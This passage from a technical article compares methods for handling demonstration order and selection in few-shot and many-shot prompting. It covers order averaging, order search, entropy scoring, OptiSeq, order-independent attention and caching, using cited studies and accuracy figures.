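Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference about half the time (treating the tests as independent). *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open models on 1,497 questions using a mixed model, a regression that estimates a separate effect for each model and treats the questions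 as a random sample. It then corrects for the number of comparisons. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses a similar approach for 22 models on three benchmarks, and also splits the variance into its sources. An evaluator could treat the prompts as a random sample too, so that the uncertainty covers new prompts as well as new questions.

### Averaging over orders

The simplest way to reduce the spread without lengthening the prompt is to run the same demonstrations in several orders and average the scores. If order contributes a standard deviation of 2 points, about the average in *Order Matters*, averaging over four orders reduces this to 1 point and over sixteen to 0.5. Reordering doesn't average out the effect of which demonstrations were chosen. Using a new set in a new order for each run takes the same number of calls and averages out both effects, so reordering one set is mainly useful to evaluators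 who don't have enough labelled examples.

Averaging scores makes the measurement steadier, but not the system that users will see. To make the system steadier, it has to combine several answers to each query. The majority vote over 20 orders that Xiang and colleagues used does this, but it takes 20 calls per query. The votes also show when an answer depends on the prompt. If they split 11 to 9, for example, the system could pass the query to a person.

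### Searching for a good order with labelled data

Li and colleagues, in *Order Matters*, also tested whether an evaluator could find a good order in advance. They put the demonstrations in up to 128 random orders, scored each on up to 1,000 labelled tuning examples, and tested the best on 500 new queries. On classification, searching 16 to 32 orders recovered over 98% of the score of the best order in hindsight. Gains levelled off at about 250 tuning examples.

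That 98% overstates the benefit of the search, because an average order already reaches 91% of the best score. Across the 36 pairings of model and classification dataset, an average order scored 54.2%, the chosen order 58.8% and the best order in hindsight 59.8%. The gain of 4.6 points is still useful, and accuracy rose in 35 of the 36 pairings. The largest improvement was for Llama 3.1 8B on DBPedia, from 32.6% to 63.7%. On tasks with written solutions, the search raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, from 31.5% to 33.3%, about half of the possible gain.

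The chosen orders did not transfer. An order that did best on grade-school maths problems scored 14.5% on competition problems, compared with 14.8% for an average order, and transferring in the other direction gained nothing either. An "order" here is a rearrangement of an alphabetical list, so there is no reason for the same one to suit different problems. Lu and colleagues' finding that good orders don't carry over between models matters more in practice. An evaluator who changes the model, the task or probably even the demonstrations has to search again, which takes 4,000 to 8,000 calls each time.

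### Choosing an order without labels

When there are no labels to spare, an evaluator can use the entropy scores from Lu and colleagues. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. Their method has four steps:

1. Put the demonstrations in every order (24 for four demonstrations) and have the model continue each prompt, so that it writes new inputs of the same kind.
2. Pool these inputs and throw away the labels that the model gave them, which may be wrong.
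3. Have the model label the pooled inputs under each order, and calculate an entropy score for that order.
4. Keep the orders with the highest scores.

They tested two scores. The global score looks at the predicted labels over all the generated inputs. If p(v) is the share that receive label v, the score is

−Σ p(v) log p(v)

With two labels, an even split scores 0.69 and a 95-to-5 split scores 0.20, so the method rejects orders that make the model give almost every input the same label. The local score averages the entropy of the model's label probabilities across inputs, so it penalizes orders that make the model overconfident.

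Across 11 datasets, the global score improved accuracy by a relative 13% and the local score by 9.6%. Both also reduced the spread in accuracy. On film reviews with GPT-2 XL, the global score reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 71.4% when two of the four demonstrations were used as a tuning set, so the global score makes good use of very few labels.

The benefit was much smaller for the largest model. Averaged over the 11 datasets, using the global score raised accuracy by 7.6 points for GPT-2 XL but only 1.1 points for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, where the standard deviation fell from 2.4 to 1.5 points. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-3 on only two demonstration sets. The method is also based on the assumption that labels should be evenly spread. On TREC, where some question types are more common than others, the global score never raised accuracy by more than 2.4 points, and it lowered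 the smallest model's accuracy by 3.1 points.

Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025), in *OptiSeq*, choose a separate order for each query, also without labels. The model answers the query under every order of the demonstrations. The method then removes the demonstrations, measures how probable the model finds each answer given only the instructions, and keeps the most probable one. With three demonstrations, it beat random orders by 10.5 points and the local entropy score by 6.5 points on a task of choosing a sequence of software tools. On classification, it beat them by about 6 and 4 points.

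*OptiSeq* is also relevant to the choice of k. Three demonstrations in the chosen order did better than four or five in a random or similarity-based order, by about 5 points on the tool task and 2 on classification. But the three-shot method needs six answers per query, so the comparison doesn't use equal compute. A majority vote over the same six answers would be a fairer baseline, but Bhope and colleagues didn't test one. The number of orders also grows quickly, from 6 for three demonstrations to 120 for five and 40,320 for eight. Because the method favours answers that have high probability under the model without any demonstrations, it would probably do badly when the demonstrations follow a rule that contradicts those answers.

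Changing how a model processes the prompt can also remove the effect of order altogether. In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) gave each demonstration the same position numbers and prevented it from attending to the others. They proved that the output is then identical in any order. In a small sentiment test with four demonstrations, accuracy with this method was often higher than with the better of two ordinary orders.

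This method needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. It may also fail in long prompts, since accuracy on Banking-77 fell sharply when each block of 50 demonstrations could attend only to itself.

### Sets with no good order

Reordering can't fix a bad set of demonstrations. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* drew 30 random sets of four examples for a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters and used 100 labelled examples to choose the best of each set's 24 orders. This raised accuracy by 8.1% on average, but accuracy on AGNews still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6% across the sets. On TREC, 9 of the 30 sets scored below the average for random examples even in their best order. With so few labelled examples, the search will sometimes have missed the true best order, but that can't explain the 47-point gap on AGNews.

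Choosing among sets of examples worked better than reordering the examples. With contextual calibration applied throughout, random examples averaged 59.6% over four tasks, reordering reached 63.5%, and picking the best of ten random sets reached 72.5%. On TREC, reordering did worse than random examples. In the same paper, a system trained to pick which examples to label helped less on larger GPT-3 models. *Order Matters* found that order and selection had similar effects in newer models, so the advantage of choosing among sets is probably smaller now.

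The methods compare as follows. The calls are for the settings described above.

| Method | Labelled examples beyond one demonstration set | Extra computation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 20 orders | None | 20 calls for every query | Differences between sets |
| Search of 16–32 orders | About 250 | 4,000–8,000 calls per set | Differences between sets |
| Entropy scores | None | Several hundred calls per set | Differences between sets; errors if labels are uneven |
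| *OptiSeq* with three demonstrations | None | 6 answers per query, plus scoring | Differences between sets |
| Best of ten sets of four | About 100, plus 36 for the other sets | About 1,000 calls | Differences between orders |

If an evaluator has a few hundred labelled examples, a sensible default is to try several sets of demonstrations, each in a random order. This tests selection and order together, and the same runs provide the spread that the evaluator needs to report. Entropy scores are a better option when only a handful of examples are available, the model's predictions are easy to obtain and the task's labels are roughly balanced.

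### Cached examples plus a few similar ones

A long prompt can also combine fixed examples with examples chosen for the query. Choosing every demonstration by its similarity to the query often raises accuracy, but it changes the whole prompt each time, so the server can't cache anything. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept a large block of random examples in the cache and added the 20 examples most similar to each query. They tested 50 to 200 demonstrations in total with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

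On four datasets, the mixture matched or beat full similarity selection, with an estimated half as much computation at 50 demonstrations and about a tenth as much at 200. These estimates are based on the number of token comparisons the model must make. If all demonstrations are equally long and the query is short, processing 200 uncached demonstrations takes 200² = 40,000 units of work. With 180 in the cache, processing the 20 new ones takes 180 × 20 + 20² = 4,000.

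Similar and random examples seem to help in different ways. On MetaTool, a test of choosing software tools, similar examples alone did no better than a zero-shot prompt. Random examples helped, and a mixture of the two did better still. On TREC with 50 question types, results with similar examples hardly improved after 50 demonstrations, while results with random examples were still improving between 150 and 200.

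The results are weaker when the pool is small. On three reasoning tasks with only 100 labelled examples each, Golchin and colleagues filled a 100-shot prompt with different mixtures of random and similar examples, which meant repeating some. The best mixtures beat a prompt containing the whole pool by about 3–6%. But each test had 150 queries, so the gain is roughly five to nine queries, and picking the best of several mixtures on those same queries exaggerates it.

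The study compares average accuracy, so it doesn't show that accuracy varies less with the mixture. Golchin and colleagues assumed that order has little or no effect in long prompts and didn't test it. Putting the similar examples last, as caching requires, also carries some risk. If most of them share a label, recency bias and majority label bias would both push the model towards that label, whether or not it is right. On the geometry problems in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, similar questions made worse demonstrations than dissimilar ones, so evaluators should test the mixture on reasoning tasks before relying on it.

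### When to use many-shot prompting

Many-shot prompting is a reasonable choice when the prompt has to supply information the model can't already have, such as a company's 77 categories of customer request or an unusual rule. It works best when the examples are short, the pool has several examples of every label, and many queries share one cached prompt. The evaluator should still balance and shuffle the labels, because leaving the examples sorted by label can reduce accuracy far more than choosing them poorly.

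Adding more examples is a poor choice when the model already does the task well without any, since they can then add little except bias and cost. It is also a poor choice when the examples are long worked solutions and the model has no thinking mode, or when the model is small and the extra examples come from a different source than the queries. In these cases, a short prompt with a tested set of examples, or none, is the better starting point.

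The choice is hardest for an evaluator with about 300 labelled examples, who could put them all in the prompt or keep 250 of them to test short prompts and choose one. None of these studies compares the two uses of the same examples. For a task with dozens of labels, the long prompt is probably better, because a short one can't show every label. For a task with two to four labels, the evaluator should probably use the 250 examples to choose a short prompt.
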